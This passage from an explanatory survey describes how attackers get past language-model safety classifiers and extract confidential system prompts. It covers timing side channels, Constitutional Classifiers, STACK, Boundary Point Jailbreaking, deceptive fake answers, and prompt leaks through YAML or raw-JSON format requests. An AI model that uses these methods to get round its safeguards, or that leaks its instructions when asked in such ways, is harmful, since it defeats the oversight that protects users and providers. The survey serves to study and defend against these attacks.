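When the harmless question came first, the refusal took about as long as a full ordinary answer, which suggested that neither service checked the prompt before the model began writing. When the harmful question came first, Bard stopped after 1.1 to 1.4 seconds, compared with 3.4 to 10.5 seconds for ordinary answers of different lengths. Bing Chat stopped in under 5 seconds, compared with 10 to 20. Deng and colleagues concluded that both services monitored answers while the model was writing them.

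Differences this large make it clear that something stopped the answers early. But timing alone can't show that it was a filter, because a model that gave a short refusal of its own would also finish quickly.

To test for keyword matching, Deng and colleagues asked for a forbidden word at a particular point in the answer. Response times generally increased the later the word was due to appear, as expected from a filter that reacts to individual words. The statistics are less convincing, because seven of the eight individual comparisons differed significantly from the predicted times, although they report no significant difference on average. They describe their picture of the defences as an approximation.

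They still used it to write a prompt designed around the filters they had inferred, and included that prompt in the data for training a language model to write more jailbreaks. The resulting prompts succeeded in 14.5% of attempts with Bard and 13.6% with Bing Chat. Some of the improvement must have come from the training, so it isn't clear how much the timing contributed.

A provider can't delete response times from its output, but it could hide the moment of detection by letting the model finish writing an answer before blocking it. Deng and colleagues point out that this wastes computation. It would also make users wait longer for a refusal.

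### What APIs return in late 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a page in its API reference, still listed token probabilities and logit bias. Customers can request the 20 most likely tokens at each position, up from five in February 2024. Support varies by model, particularly among newer reasoning models, so OpenAI's strongest models may not return probabilities. The response format also includes the number of hidden reasoning tokens, which could be another side channel.

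Anthropic already withheld token probabilities in 2024. In 2025, Labunets and colleagues wrote that providers generally returned either no probabilities or only a small subset, which they considered too little to guide a search effectively. The results on GPT-4o suggest that a small subset can be enough, at least for attacks that need the probability of only one word.

Most of the evidence comes from models that have been retired or soon will be. OpenAI scheduled the versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o used in these attacks for shutdown in September and October 2026. But a more recent study, *What do your logits know?* (2026), suggests that even short lists of probabilities can reveal features of the input that the user hadn't asked about. Using only the model's top 20 logits, a simple classifier trained on as few as 100 examples could identify many of these features more often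 than chance.

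## Refusal messages and the verdicts of safety classifiers

Even if a developer removes every number from an API's output, users can still see whether the system refused a request. The developer must decide how much else to tell them. An explained refusal names the rule that applied and may suggest a version of the request the system would accept. A generic refusal uses the same polite sentence whatever the reason. A bare block returns an error code or nothing.

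If a system refuses to tell the network administrator how a computer worm spreads, an explanation of the refusal would help them rephrase the question. A generic refusal would leave them guessing at the reason, and a block with no message might look like a technical fault. But somebody writing a worm could also use the explanation to work out what to change in their request.

Research on jailbreak defences mostly measures how often ordinary users are refused, and seldom how they react to a refusal's wording. Soosahabi and Namsani (2026), in *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems*, propose replacing some refusals with misleading answers, but they did not study the effect on innocent users. They accept that such users may sometimes need a clear refusal to warn them or explain the rules. They discuss what refusals give attackers at much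 greater length.

### What an automated attack learns from a refusal

Soosahabi and Namsani model an attacker who sends prompts automatically and uses a judge, usually another language model, to pick out the replies that look like successes. Suppose the developer's classifier misses a share $\beta_D$ of harmful answers, and the attacker's judge overlooks a share $\beta_A$ of real successes. In the worst case for the developer, every prompt would get a harmful answer if the classifier weren't there. The chance of at least one recognised success in $N$ independent attempts is then

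$$1-\bigl(1-\beta_D(1-\beta_A)\bigr)^N.$$

This is the earlier formula for repeated attempts, with the chance of success split into two parts. If the classifier misses 1% of harmful answers and the judge misses 10% of successes, each attempt has a 0.9% chance of producing a success that the attacker notices. After 500 attempts, the chance of at least one such success is 99%.

In the model, the judge never mistakes a refusal for a success. This assumption is realistic for all three kinds of refusal, because each is easy to recognise, so their wording doesn't affect the formula. Wording could still matter if it helped the attacker write better prompts, because each attempt would then be more likely to succeed than the last. Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak* that standard refusals do help in this way, by guiding attackers from naive first attempts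 to stronger ones. PAIR gained little from long conversations, which suggests that refusals sometimes help attackers only slightly.

On this account, a developer gains more from a classifier that misses less than from a vaguer refusal.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published the most detailed tests of such classifiers. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of the kinds of content the system should allow and block. It might allow explanations of school chemistry and block advice on purifying restricted chemicals. A language model uses the list to write many examples of allowed and blocked content. The researchers then translate and paraphrase the examples or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and use the results to train an input classifier and an output classifier.

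After each token the model writes, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the answer stops there. Sharma and colleagues left some details of the method out of their paper "to preserve system security".

They first tested a prototype by red-teaming, which means having people attack a system to find its weaknesses. They invited 405 people and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get the model to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which shares the paper's title, reports 183 active participants and more than 3,000 hours of work over two months. Nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give, though some participants did extract harmful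 information.

One participant seemed to have succeeded, but only because a programming error let the system send up to 128 tokens of an answer after the classifier had flagged it. Errors in the surrounding software can therefore undermine the defence even when the classifier is good.

The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. In Anthropic's test on 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks, an improved version cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. It also increased computing costs by 23.7%.

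In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a protected model for a week. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions about chemical weapons. For five days nobody got the model to answer all eight, but four people did in the last two days. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and that another had come close.

Anthropic gives two reasons why the contest was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions to know. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could have updated them as it noticed weaknesses. The first reason implies that feedback helps attackers, but nobody ran the same contest without the grader, so its effect is unknown.

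The software developer Simon Willison objected to the focus on universal jailbreaks because he thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have revealed worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues chose universal jailbreaks because they think a person without expertise needs reliable, detailed answers at almost every step of making such a weapon. That standard is reasonable for weapons that take many steps to make, but it makes the classifiers look stronger than they would against a threat where one good answer is enough.

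### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses in the original design. Attackers could get a forbidden request past the input classifier by scattering it through harmless-looking text. They could also have the model answer in code words, which the output classifier could hardly interpret without seeing the question. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced both classifiers with an "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with the question.

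This classifier took 50% more computation to run, so Anthropic added a lighter first stage that checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to it. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a very simple classifier that reads the protected model's activations. The model computes these anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Anthropic estimates that the whole system adds about 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.

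The table compares four versions. A jailbreak counts as serious here if it got answers to more than five of the eight target questions, each with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer.

| Version | Serious jailbreaks found | Attack queries | Jailbreaks per 100,000 queries | Computing cost compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 100% |
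| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 150% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 28% |
| Two stages with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 3.5% |

Red-teamers spent about 1,700 hours on the last version and found no universal jailbreak. In a month-long trial on real traffic, that version flagged only 0.05% of requests.

The saving in computation is clear, but there were too few jailbreaks to show precisely how much safer the system became. If the last version had been no better than the original, testers would have been expected to find three or four serious jailbreaks in 198,000 queries, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The bounty's rules and questions also changed between tests. Cunningham and colleagues note in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version without the probe, after considerable effort and with automated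 tools.

The probe may also make it harder for attackers to practise. An outsider can train a text classifier on an open-weight model and test attacks on it, but can't see the activations that a probe on a closed model reads.

### Knowing which component blocked a request

A protected model has at least three barriers: the input classifier, the model's own training to refuse, and the output classifier. An attacker who can tell which one stopped a request can work on getting past them one at a time.

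McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) tested this in *STACK* on a system they built from open-weight models. They put an input and an output classifier around Qwen3-14B and set them strictly enough to refuse 15% of harmless requests, far more than most companies would accept. They then tried PAP, an existing attack that rewrites requests using persuasion techniques. With 40 rewrites per request, it never succeeded on ClearHarm, a set of requests with no innocent use.

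The researchers' own attack, STACK, finds a way past each barrier separately and then combines these methods. The attacker sees which component blocked each request, but no scores. The best version succeeded on 71% of the ClearHarm requests, counting only answers that an automated judge gave the highest rating for harm.

McKenzie and colleagues also considered an attacker who can't tell which component is responsible for a refusal. They developed the classifier jailbreaks on their own substitute system and transferred them to the target, where the attack succeeded on 33% of requests.

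The drop in success rate from 71% to 33% may not be due only to hiding the component, because the two attacks differed in other ways. The second had full access to the substitute's classifiers, including their scores, and used 15 hours of GPU time, compared with 507 for the first. The researchers also saved time by testing the transferred jailbreaks on the target's individual components, which the attacker they were simulating couldn't do, although they say the attack could work without that step. A fair test would run the same attack on the same system with and without the signal.

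McKenzie and colleagues report that Anthropic's API disclosed which component had blocked a request to Claude Opus 4. OpenAI's API did not disclose this for GPT-5, but an attacker could infer it from side channels over several queries. The researchers found vulnerabilities in both systems by attacking one component at a time.

They recommend making all refusals look alike, for example by having the main model write the refusal even when a classifier has blocked the request. To hide differences in timing, the system could run every stage even after an early one has flagged the request. To defend against transferred attacks, they advise companies not to release their classifiers or closely related models, and to train the classifiers on private data so that an attacker's substitute resembles them less.

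Identical refusals would also make it harder for honest customers to find out why a harmless application keeps failing. Anthropic returns a policy category with many blocked requests, which helps these customers but probably still lets an attacker distinguish a classifier's block from the model's own refusal.

### Boundary Point Jailbreaking

Even if a developer takes this advice and reveals only whether the system flagged a request, that can be enough for an attacker. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, presents an automated attack on classifiers that uses only this one bit of information per query.

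The difficulty for an attacker is that a good classifier flags a clearly harmful request almost every time, whatever small change the attacker makes. If $p$ is the chance that a request passes, the average information in one verdict is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. When a request has an even chance of passing, the verdict carries one full bit. When the chance is 1 in 10,000, it carries about 0.0015 bits, almost 700 times less. An attacker who tests only the real target therefore learns next to nothing from each query and can't tell a slightly better attack from a slightly worse one.

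An optician comparing two lenses has a similar problem. If the patient can't read the bottom line of the chart with either lens, the optician has to use a line the patient can partly read to tell which lens is better.

Boundary Point Jailbreaking (BPJ) likewise uses easier versions of the forbidden text, which the classifier flags only some of the time. Each verdict is a yes or no, but the share of easier versions that pass gives the attacker a graded score. As the attack improves, the attacker moves to harder versions until the attack works on the original text. The name refers to test cases near the classifier's boundary between passing and flagging, because verdicts on these cases are the most informative.

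Hiding a classifier's score therefore makes it harder, but not impossible, to obtain. The same was true of logits, which attackers still reconstructed after OpenAI changed its API.

Davies and colleagues tested BPJ in November 2025 on Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which protected Claude Sonnet 4.5, and on the input classifier that protected GPT-5. They developed the attack on one set of text, then tried it on new questions about misuse of biology. The scores below measure how many of a marking scheme's technical details appeared in the answers. The averages exclude empty replies, such as those a classifier blocked.

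| | Anthropic's classifiers | OpenAI's input classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to develop the attack | 660,000 | 800,000 |
| Cost | $330 | $210 |
| Average score without the attack | 0% | 0% |
| Average score with the attack | 25.5% | 75.6% |
| Best score in 50 queries | 39.9% | 94.3% |
| Average score with simple follow-up prompting | 68% | Not given |
| Best score with follow-up prompting | 80.4% | Not given |

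The two companies' scores aren't comparable, because Davies and colleagues used different questions for each. Anthropic confirmed that it knew of no earlier fully automated black-box attack that had worked against its classifiers, and that the result would have met the standard for a universal jailbreak in its bounty programme. OpenAI confirmed that BPJ was the first automated attack it knew of to beat GPT-5's input classifier without starting from a human-written attack.

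The researchers used accounts that were exempt from bans, and they say repeated flags would probably have got ordinary accounts banned. BPJ defeated only the classifiers, so the researchers added a separate jailbreak, which people had found by hand, to get past the models' refusal training.

The low prices also leave out months of research and development. Davies and colleagues point out that Anthropic designed its classifiers to stop less skilled attackers, who might have less time and money and struggle to build BPJ at all. The researchers withheld the attack strings, the code and some details of the method, and watched experienced engineers try to rebuild the attack from the paper. The engineers needed a lot of further work, so withholding this material seems to have slowed the spread of the attack, at least for a while.

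The attack also worked on Anthropic's later systems. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran BPJ against the company's deployed classifiers and obtained 135 versions of the attack from a single run. They tried these on 25 harmful biology prompts with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Between 92% and 100% of the exchanges got past the latest classifier, and the models kept nearly all their ability. These percentages count every exchange the classifier didn't block, whether or not the answer was harmful. It is unclear whether the test included the probe.

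### Monitoring across requests and banning accounts

Anthropic reproduced BPJ and shared some early ideas for defending against it, which Davies and colleagues report without giving figures. Probes may resist the attack better than classifiers that read text. Training a classifier on successful BPJ strings may help it recognise new ones. Choosing at random between two similar classifiers for each request may also help, even if BPJ can beat either alone.

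The last idea probably works because less consistent verdicts make it harder for an attacker to detect a small improvement in the attack. The attacker can average out this noise by sending more queries, but that costs money and produces more flags. Davies and colleagues did not test BPJ on classifiers whose verdicts vary a lot.

They doubt that any defence that looks at one exchange at a time can fully prevent BPJ, and recommend also monitoring for patterns across many requests. The attack is easy to notice during development because the attacker deliberately sends requests that the classifier will often flag. If the classifier flagged a tenth of the 660,000 queries and the company banned any account after 100 flags, the attacker would use up 660 accounts.

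A classifier that rarely flags innocent people makes such a rule practical. With a flag rate of 0.05%, someone who sends 2,000 ordinary requests should expect about one flag. But a company that passes on a million requests from its own customers should expect about 500, so the provider can't apply the same limit to everyone. For such a company, the provider would have to look at the rate of flags, how similar the flagged requests are, or which customers sent them.

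Attackers can respond by spreading their queries over many accounts, or by developing most of the attack on another system. The transferred version of STACK needed only 40 queries per request on the target system, and McKenzie and colleagues note that monitoring would be less likely to catch it, but they expect it to fail against classifiers that check an answer while the model is writing it, as Anthropic's do. A finished universal jailbreak triggers few flags, so a provider has the best chance of noticing an attacker who is still searching for one.

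After its public contest in 2025, Anthropic similarly suggested investigating users who repeatedly set off the classifiers and updating the classifiers if it found a weakness. The argument for monitoring and bans is strong for attacks like BPJ that need hundreds of thousands of queries, but none of these studies measured how many attacks such measures would stop, how quickly, or how many innocent customers would lose access.

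### Misleading answers

A developer could also corrupt the signal instead of hiding it. When the system detects an attack, it returns a response that looks like a forbidden answer but contains no usable information. An automated attacker may then record a success and stop.

When the protected model refuses a request, ProAct, the method of Zhao and colleagues, has a second model write a fake answer from a short summary of the request. Another model judges whether the fake looks convincing and sends it back for revision if it doesn't. Many fakes are meaningless text in a code such as Base64, which looks like a disguised answer.

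Zhao and colleagues tested ProAct on GPT-4.1 mini, alone and together with three other defences. They used two strong automated attacks: DAGR, which sends single prompts, and X-Teaming, which holds conversations. The table gives the attacks' average success rates over four sets of harmful requests.

| Existing defence | DAGR, ordinary refusals | DAGR, fake answers | X-Teaming, ordinary refusals | X-Teaming, fake answers |
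|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 35% | 91% | 30% |
| Safety reminder in the system prompt | 33% | 24% | 80% | 20% |
| Input filter | 55% | 20% | 66% | 30% |
| Output filter | 46% | 37% | 15% | 1% |

The ProAct paper attributes the improvement to how often each defence must detect the attack. A defence that only refuses must detect it at every step, whereas one detection can be enough if a fake answer makes the attacker stop. But the benefit varied widely between models. On one set of requests, ProAct reduced X-Teaming's success rate with Llama-3-8B only from 79% to 69%.

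It is also unclear exactly what these rates measure. Zhao and colleagues say they took them from the attack tools' own reports, but a tool that classified a fake answer as real should have reported a success.

Soosahabi and Namsani counted successes more carefully. Two language models checked every answer that an attack tool marked as a success, apart from the system's own misleading replies, and a person settled any disagreements. The researchers attacked two weak open-weight models, each protected by a classifier, with three tools and 50 requests per test. The tools succeeded on 41 of 300 attempts in total when the system gave ordinary refusals, and on one when it gave misleading answers.

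Their model of the attack shows why this might work and when it would fail. Let $\gamma$ be the share of misleading answers that the attacker's judge accepts as successes. If the attacker would otherwise succeed on every prompt, as before, the share of apparent successes that are real is

$$\eta=\frac{\beta_D(1-\beta_A)}{\beta_D(1-\beta_A)+\gamma(1-\beta_D)}.$$

An attacker who can check $K$ of them properly finds a real one with a probability of at most

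$$1-(1-\eta)^K.$$

In the earlier example, the classifier missed 1% of harmful answers and the judge overlooked 10% of successes. If the judge also accepts half of the misleading answers, fewer than 2% of apparent successes are real. An attacker who checks only one apparent success will almost certainly find a misleading answer, however many prompts the program sends. Of the six judges that Soosahabi and Namsani tested, five accepted between 63% and 98% of the misleading answers, and the sixth accepted 43%.

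The protection disappears if the attacker can check results easily. With ten checks, the attacker's chance of finding a real success rises to about 16%, and with 100 it is above 80%. Soosahabi and Namsani therefore exclude cases where the attacker can easily verify every result. Somebody who wants working malware can often test the code by running it, while somebody who wants instructions for making a weapon may have no safe or quick way to test them. Misleading answers should therefore protect better against requests whose results are hard to test.

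Part of the measured effect also comes from how the tools work. GPTFuzz, one of the three, stopped after an average of 6 or 7 rounds when it received misleading answers, compared with 34 to 38 when it received refusals, because it counted the first convincing fake as a success. An attacker who knew about the defence could set the tool to continue, or use a stricter judge. Soosahabi and Namsani reply that a stricter judge would also reject more real successes, and that more careful checking would remove much of the advantage of automation.

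Misleading answers could harm innocent users more than even a vague refusal would. People whose harmless requests the system wrongly refuses would receive nonsense presented as an answer, with no sign that they should look elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues report that ProAct had no effect on a standard test of how well models follow instructions, but ordinary instructions seldom lead to a refusal, so the test barely covers these cases. Soosahabi and Namsani suggest reserving misleading answers for when the system detects an attack with high confidence, and consider them better suited to exchanges between automated agents, where no human user would be confused.

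## Secret system prompts

An application's system prompt is usually much the same for all its users, so one person who extracts it can publish it for everyone else. Pape, Mavali and colleagues (2024) report in *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models* that this has happened to thousands of commercial tools, including Microsoft's Bing and several of OpenAI's models.

### Why developers keep system prompts confidential

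A system prompt can turn a general-purpose model into a specific product. It describes the assistant's job and tone, and may list the tools the assistant can use. Customers can build a custom GPT, a specialised version of ChatGPT, with only a system prompt. Developers often add an instruction not to reveal the prompt.

One reason to keep a system prompt secret is to prevent copying. Many companies build on the same few models, so the prompt may be most of what distinguishes one product from another. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, point out that anyone who has the prompt can essentially reproduce the product. People also sell prompts on online marketplaces.

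Some prompts also contain secrets such as passwords or access keys, which an attacker could use directly. This is an ordinary computer security problem and has little to do with jailbreaks.

The motive related to jailbreaks is the fear that people can evade a rule more easily if they know it. Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026) argue in *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks* that attackers can use leaked instructions to study an assistant's guardrails and capabilities, and then design more targeted attacks. They add that even a partial leak may encourage attackers to keep looking for a jailbreak.

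### Extracting a prompt and checking that it is real

The model receives the system prompt and the user's message through the same channel, so a user can often get the prompt by asking for it in the right way. But models can invent plausible prompts, and an outsider has no original to compare them with.

Zhang and colleagues first measured extraction on prompts they already knew. They wrote five short requests for the model to repeat what it had been told, and had GPT-4 paraphrase these into 100 more. An extraction counted as approximately correct if

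$$\frac{|\mathrm{LCS}(p,g)|}{|p|} \ge 0.9,$$

where $p$ is the real prompt, $g$ is the attacker's guess, and LCS is the longest series of tokens that occurs in both in the same order. The guess could therefore miss up to a tenth of the prompt. By this standard they extracted 86% of the prompts from GPT-4, at a cost of less than $1 each, and between 68% and 95% from the other ten models.

The researchers compared the replies to tell real prompts from invented ones, since a real prompt should come out much the same each time, while an invented one tends to vary. They trained a small model on 16,000 extractions to estimate how much of the real prompt each one contained, based on how well it agreed with the others. Of the guesses in which this model had at least 90% confidence, usually more than 90% were correct, though the figure was about 80% for Alpaca-7B, one of the weaker models.

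Zhang and colleagues asked commercial products for their prompts in other languages, translated the replies into English and checked whether the translations agreed. Bing Chat revealed its prompt in Japanese but not in English, probably because a filter checked for the English text. They could test the method better on Claude 3, because a version of its system prompt from March 2024 was public. The extracted text was very similar, but it lacked three sentences and had one extra. The same differences appeared in several languages, so they think Anthropic may have changed the prompt in the meantime.

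An extracted prompt can also help identify a model that a company has not named. Zhang and colleagues ran the extracted prompt on six candidate models and chose the one whose answers most resembled the service's. They identified the correct model for 72% of 60 test services. An attacker who knows the underlying model can then practise attacks on it without querying the service.

### Nine defences against an adaptive attacker

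Early extraction attacks used a fixed list of requests. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, built an adaptive attacker. They put three invented secrets, including a login token, in the system prompt of an assistant based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the model's safety filters turned off. A second copy of Gemini sent ten attacks per round, kept the most successful and rewrote them for the next round. The researchers tried more than 20,000 attacks on nine set-ups.

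Each secret that appeared in a reply added 0.3 to the attack's score, the assistant's name added 0.1, and each phrase of at least seven consecutive words from the prompt added 0.05. The table shows how long each set-up lasted before an attack scored at least 0.9, the score for revealing all three secrets.

| Defence | How it works | Rounds until a score of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 9 or fewer |
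| Input filter | Blocks messages that look like attacks | 39 |
| Confidentiality rules | The prompt forbids revealing credentials | 49 |
| Marked input | Tags tell the model to treat the user's text as data | 84 |
| Ranked instructions | The prompt claims priority over the user | 247 |
| Repeated rules | Security rules at the start and end of the prompt | 277 |
| Output filter | Separate code blocks replies that contain text from the prompt | Not reached in 500 |
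| All of these together | | Not reached in 500 |
| All except the output filter | | Not reached in 500 |

Short tests would have been misleading, because leaks usually stayed minor for many rounds and then became severe within a single round. After 25 rounds, the worst leak past the repeated rules had scored only 0.05.

Deep and colleagues conclude that every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, and that only output filtering held. This is true of each defence used alone. But when all of them except the output filter were combined, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, and the highest score was 0.1. A single complete secret would have scored 0.3, so no secret leaked in full.

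The output filter's perfect record is weaker evidence than it seems, because the filter blocked replies that contained text from the prompt and the scoring looked for the same thing. A reply that paraphrased or encoded a secret could have passed the filter without being counted as a leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both methods miss such leaks. They also report that their attacker sometimes learned about a secret from changes in the model's refusals, without the model writing it out.

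The paper reports 15,000 attacks on the output filter but describes six runs of 5,000 each. Most of its authors work for Swept AI, which sells tests of AI systems, and the paper recommends the company's tools by name.

Zhang and colleagues had already got past a similar filter. That filter returned nothing if a reply shared five consecutive words with the prompt, which stopped all of their original attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They then told three open-weight models to disguise the prompt as they wrote it out. This recovered almost no prompts from Alpaca-7B, about 35% from Vicuna-33B and about 72% from Llama-2-70B. The weaker models mostly failed to follow the disguise instructions, so this kind of filter may protect less as models become more capable.

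A filter must also cover every place where the model can write. In *Exploiting LLM Write Primitives*, the security company Praetorian describes extracting a system prompt from an assistant that gave only canned replies in the chat. The model could still fill in the application's forms, which a filter on the chat alone would not check.

Deep and colleagues also tested newer models with their ordinary safety settings on and no added defence. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 revealed everything within 10 rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds to reach its worst leak, a reply containing all three secrets. Each model attacked a copy of itself, so differences between the attackers may explain part of the gap.

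### Requests for a different format

A model that refuses to reveal its prompt may still write it out as a settings file. Sahu and colleagues at the testing company Keysight wrote 80 system prompts and kept 46 that their models consistently refused to reveal on direct request. They then asked seven models for the same prompts in various codes and file formats.

Ordinary file formats worked much better than codes. When the researchers asked for YAML, a format that programs use for settings, the models leaked at least part of the prompt in 50% to 96% of cases, depending on the model. The range was 4% to 26% for Base64 and 0% to 20% for Morse code. Sahu and colleagues think the models treat a request for a format like YAML as a harmless formatting task rather than a request for secrets. This resembles the mismatched generalisation that Wei and colleagues described.

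The judge in these tests counted any fragment or paraphrase as a leak, so the figures don't show how often a whole prompt or a secret key leaked.

Sahu and colleagues also had a reasoning model rewrite the prompts with more explicit confidentiality rules. Leaks through YAML fell from 61% to 4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only from 96% to 63% with GPT-4.1 mini. They tested the rewritten prompts with the same requests as before. An attacker who adapted to the new rules would probably do better, since the confidentiality rules that Deep and colleagues tested lasted only 49 rounds.

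A case from November 2026 shows a similar weakness in a real product. *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026), from the security company Quarkslab, describes an authorised attack on a customer's support assistant in a test environment. The first 130 attempts failed. Nearly all of them asked the assistant to reveal something about itself. The testers then began to specify the format of its answers, asking for raw data instead of its usual prose, and attempt 131 produced the first leak.

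The assistant never revealed its system prompt, even after more than 200 attempts. But it revealed much of the system around the prompt: the component that routed questions, the agents behind that component, the tools they called, the inputs to those tools, and internal procedures written for support staff. It also revealed the output of its safety classifier. A leak like this could remove the protection developers get from hiding a classifier's verdicts from attackers.

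El Yadini blames the application for passing on whatever the model wrote, and recommends filtering the output. The published examples come from a mock-up built to protect the customer's identity, so they show how the attack works but not how often it succeeds. A filter that looked only for the text of the system prompt would have missed all of these leaks.

### Prompt obfuscation

Pape and colleagues accept that attackers will get the prompt out and try to make it useless to them. Their method, which Pape and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025, replaces the system prompt with an unreadable one that has the same effect. It starts from random text and searches for the replacement $s'$ that minimises

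$$\sum_{u \in U} \ell(s, s', u),$$

where $s$ is the original prompt, $U$ is a set of sample user messages, and $\ell$ measures how much the model's output to message $u$ changes when $s'$ takes the place of $s$.

They first used GCG, the algorithm that Zou and colleagues used to find jailbreak strings, to look for replacements made of ordinary tokens. The results looked like gibberish but revealed the original instructions. For example, the replacement for an instruction to talk like a pirate contained the words "speak" and "pirate". When the researchers penalised readable text, the replacements imitated the original less well.

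The better version optimises embeddings instead of tokens. An embedding is the long list of numbers that a model looks up to represent a token before processing it. Pape and colleagues adjusted these numbers directly, so the replacement prompt no longer corresponded to any text. On Llama 3.1 8B, its answers were about as similar to the original prompt's answers as two sets of answers from the original prompt were to each other.

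They then attacked it with Zhang and colleagues' 105 requests. An average of 2.5 to 18 requests, depending on the prompt, returned an ordinary prompt word for word, and none returned an obfuscated one. When they lowered the threshold for a match from 90% of the prompt to 50%, they got one match, which turned out to be a coincidence. An attacker who had both the model's weights and the obfuscated prompt could recover fragments such as "pirate accent", but few real attackers would have the prompt's embeddings or a way to get them.

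These tests are easier on the defence than a real attack in some respects. The prompts were only about ten tokens long, and the attack requests were a fixed list written for ordinary prompts. The researchers also obfuscated a longer prompt leaked from a custom GPT, and it still worked, but they ran the extraction attacks only on the short prompts. The method also requires access to the model's embedding layer, which developers have with open-weight models but usually not with somebody else's closed model.

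Obfuscation has a more basic limit as a defence against jailbreaks, because the obfuscated prompt has to make the model behave as the original did. A user can still see that the assistant talks like a pirate or declines to discuss a certain subject. Obfuscation protects the wording, which matters to a company worried about copying, but an attacker who wants to get round a rule mainly needs to know what the rule does, and can find that out by testing it.

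### Treating the prompt as public

By contrast, OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used guidance on software security, has long advised developers not to treat a system prompt as a secret or a security control. Its *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* recommends keeping passwords out of the prompt and enforcing important limits in separate software. It also warns that attackers can work out many of its rules just by using the assistant, even if they never see the exact wording.

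One of its examples is a bank's chatbot whose system prompt states a daily transaction limit of $5,000. If only the prompt enforces that limit, hiding the prompt doesn't fix the weakness, because a customer who talks the model into ignoring the limit can exceed it even without having read the prompt. If the bank's own software checks every transaction, knowing the limit doesn't help a customer exceed it.

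In August 2026, OWASP renamed this entry "Hidden Context Exposure" and broadened it to include material such as tool descriptions, permissions and retrieved documents, as Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) reports. Such material made up much of what leaked in the Quarkslab case. The project's leaders advise developers to assume that attackers will fool the model and to build the surrounding system so that "nothing important breaks".

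Some people go further and argue that developers should publish their system prompts. The blogger rharang does so in *Thoughts on the 2025 OWASP Top 10 for LLMs release*, calling the prompts "basically public". Anthropic began publishing the system prompts for its Claude apps in its release notes in August 2024. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, posted the prompts for its chatbot Grok on the code-sharing site GitHub in May 2025, after an unauthorised change had made Grok bring up South African politics in unrelated conversations. Publishing the prompts lets users see how a company is steering its model, which they could otherwise learn only from leaks.

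The owner of a system prompt can easily replace it after a leak, which is one property Kerckhoffs wanted in a secret. But replacing a cipher's key is worthwhile because the new key is hard to find, and changing a prompt achieves little if an attacker can extract each new one for less than a dollar. The argument for secrecy is stronger for particular items in a prompt, such as the hidden tokens that Sahu and colleagues say some developers include to detect tampering. These tokens would stop working if everybody knew them.

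The evidence above doesn't settle whether knowing the prompt makes jailbreaks more successful. Deep, Sahu and their colleagues counted leaks but did not test whether the leaked text helped with a jailbreak. OWASP describes a hypothetical attacker who extracts a prompt and then gets round its rules. Meiri (2026), in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, draws on research into more than 170 assistants to argue that details of an assistant's tools and limits can turn a generic attack into "a highly targeted threat". Meiri does not compare attacks with and without those details, and works for Akamai, which was about to release a detector for this kind of probing.

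Whether hiding a system prompt helps prevent jailbreaks probably depends on where the application's protection comes from. The Claude 3 system prompt that Anthropic published covers matters such as the date, answer length and how to handle controversial opinions, but it has no rules about weapons or malware. A model's refusals on those subjects come largely from its training and from separate classifiers, and reading the prompt reveals almost nothing about either.

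Knowing the prompt should help an attacker more when the prompt contains the only rule against something, because the attacker can look for a request that the rule's wording doesn't cover. Even then, keeping the prompt secret may only delay the attack. In one of Deep and colleagues' examples, the attacker learned from the assistant's replies that one way of referring to the system prompt led to a block and that a near-synonym did not. It kept the wording that worked, and a later version of the attack extracted almost the whole prompt.

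## Why developers hide reasoning traces, and whether that stops jailbreaks

When developers explain why they hide reasoning traces, they mostly give reasons other than preventing jailbreaks. An attacker could still learn far more from a trace than from a refusal message. Unlike a system prompt, a trace concerns one particular request. If a model refuses to explain how a computer worm spreads, its trace may record which words it flagged, which rule it checked the request against and how close it came to answering.

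### The reasons developers have given

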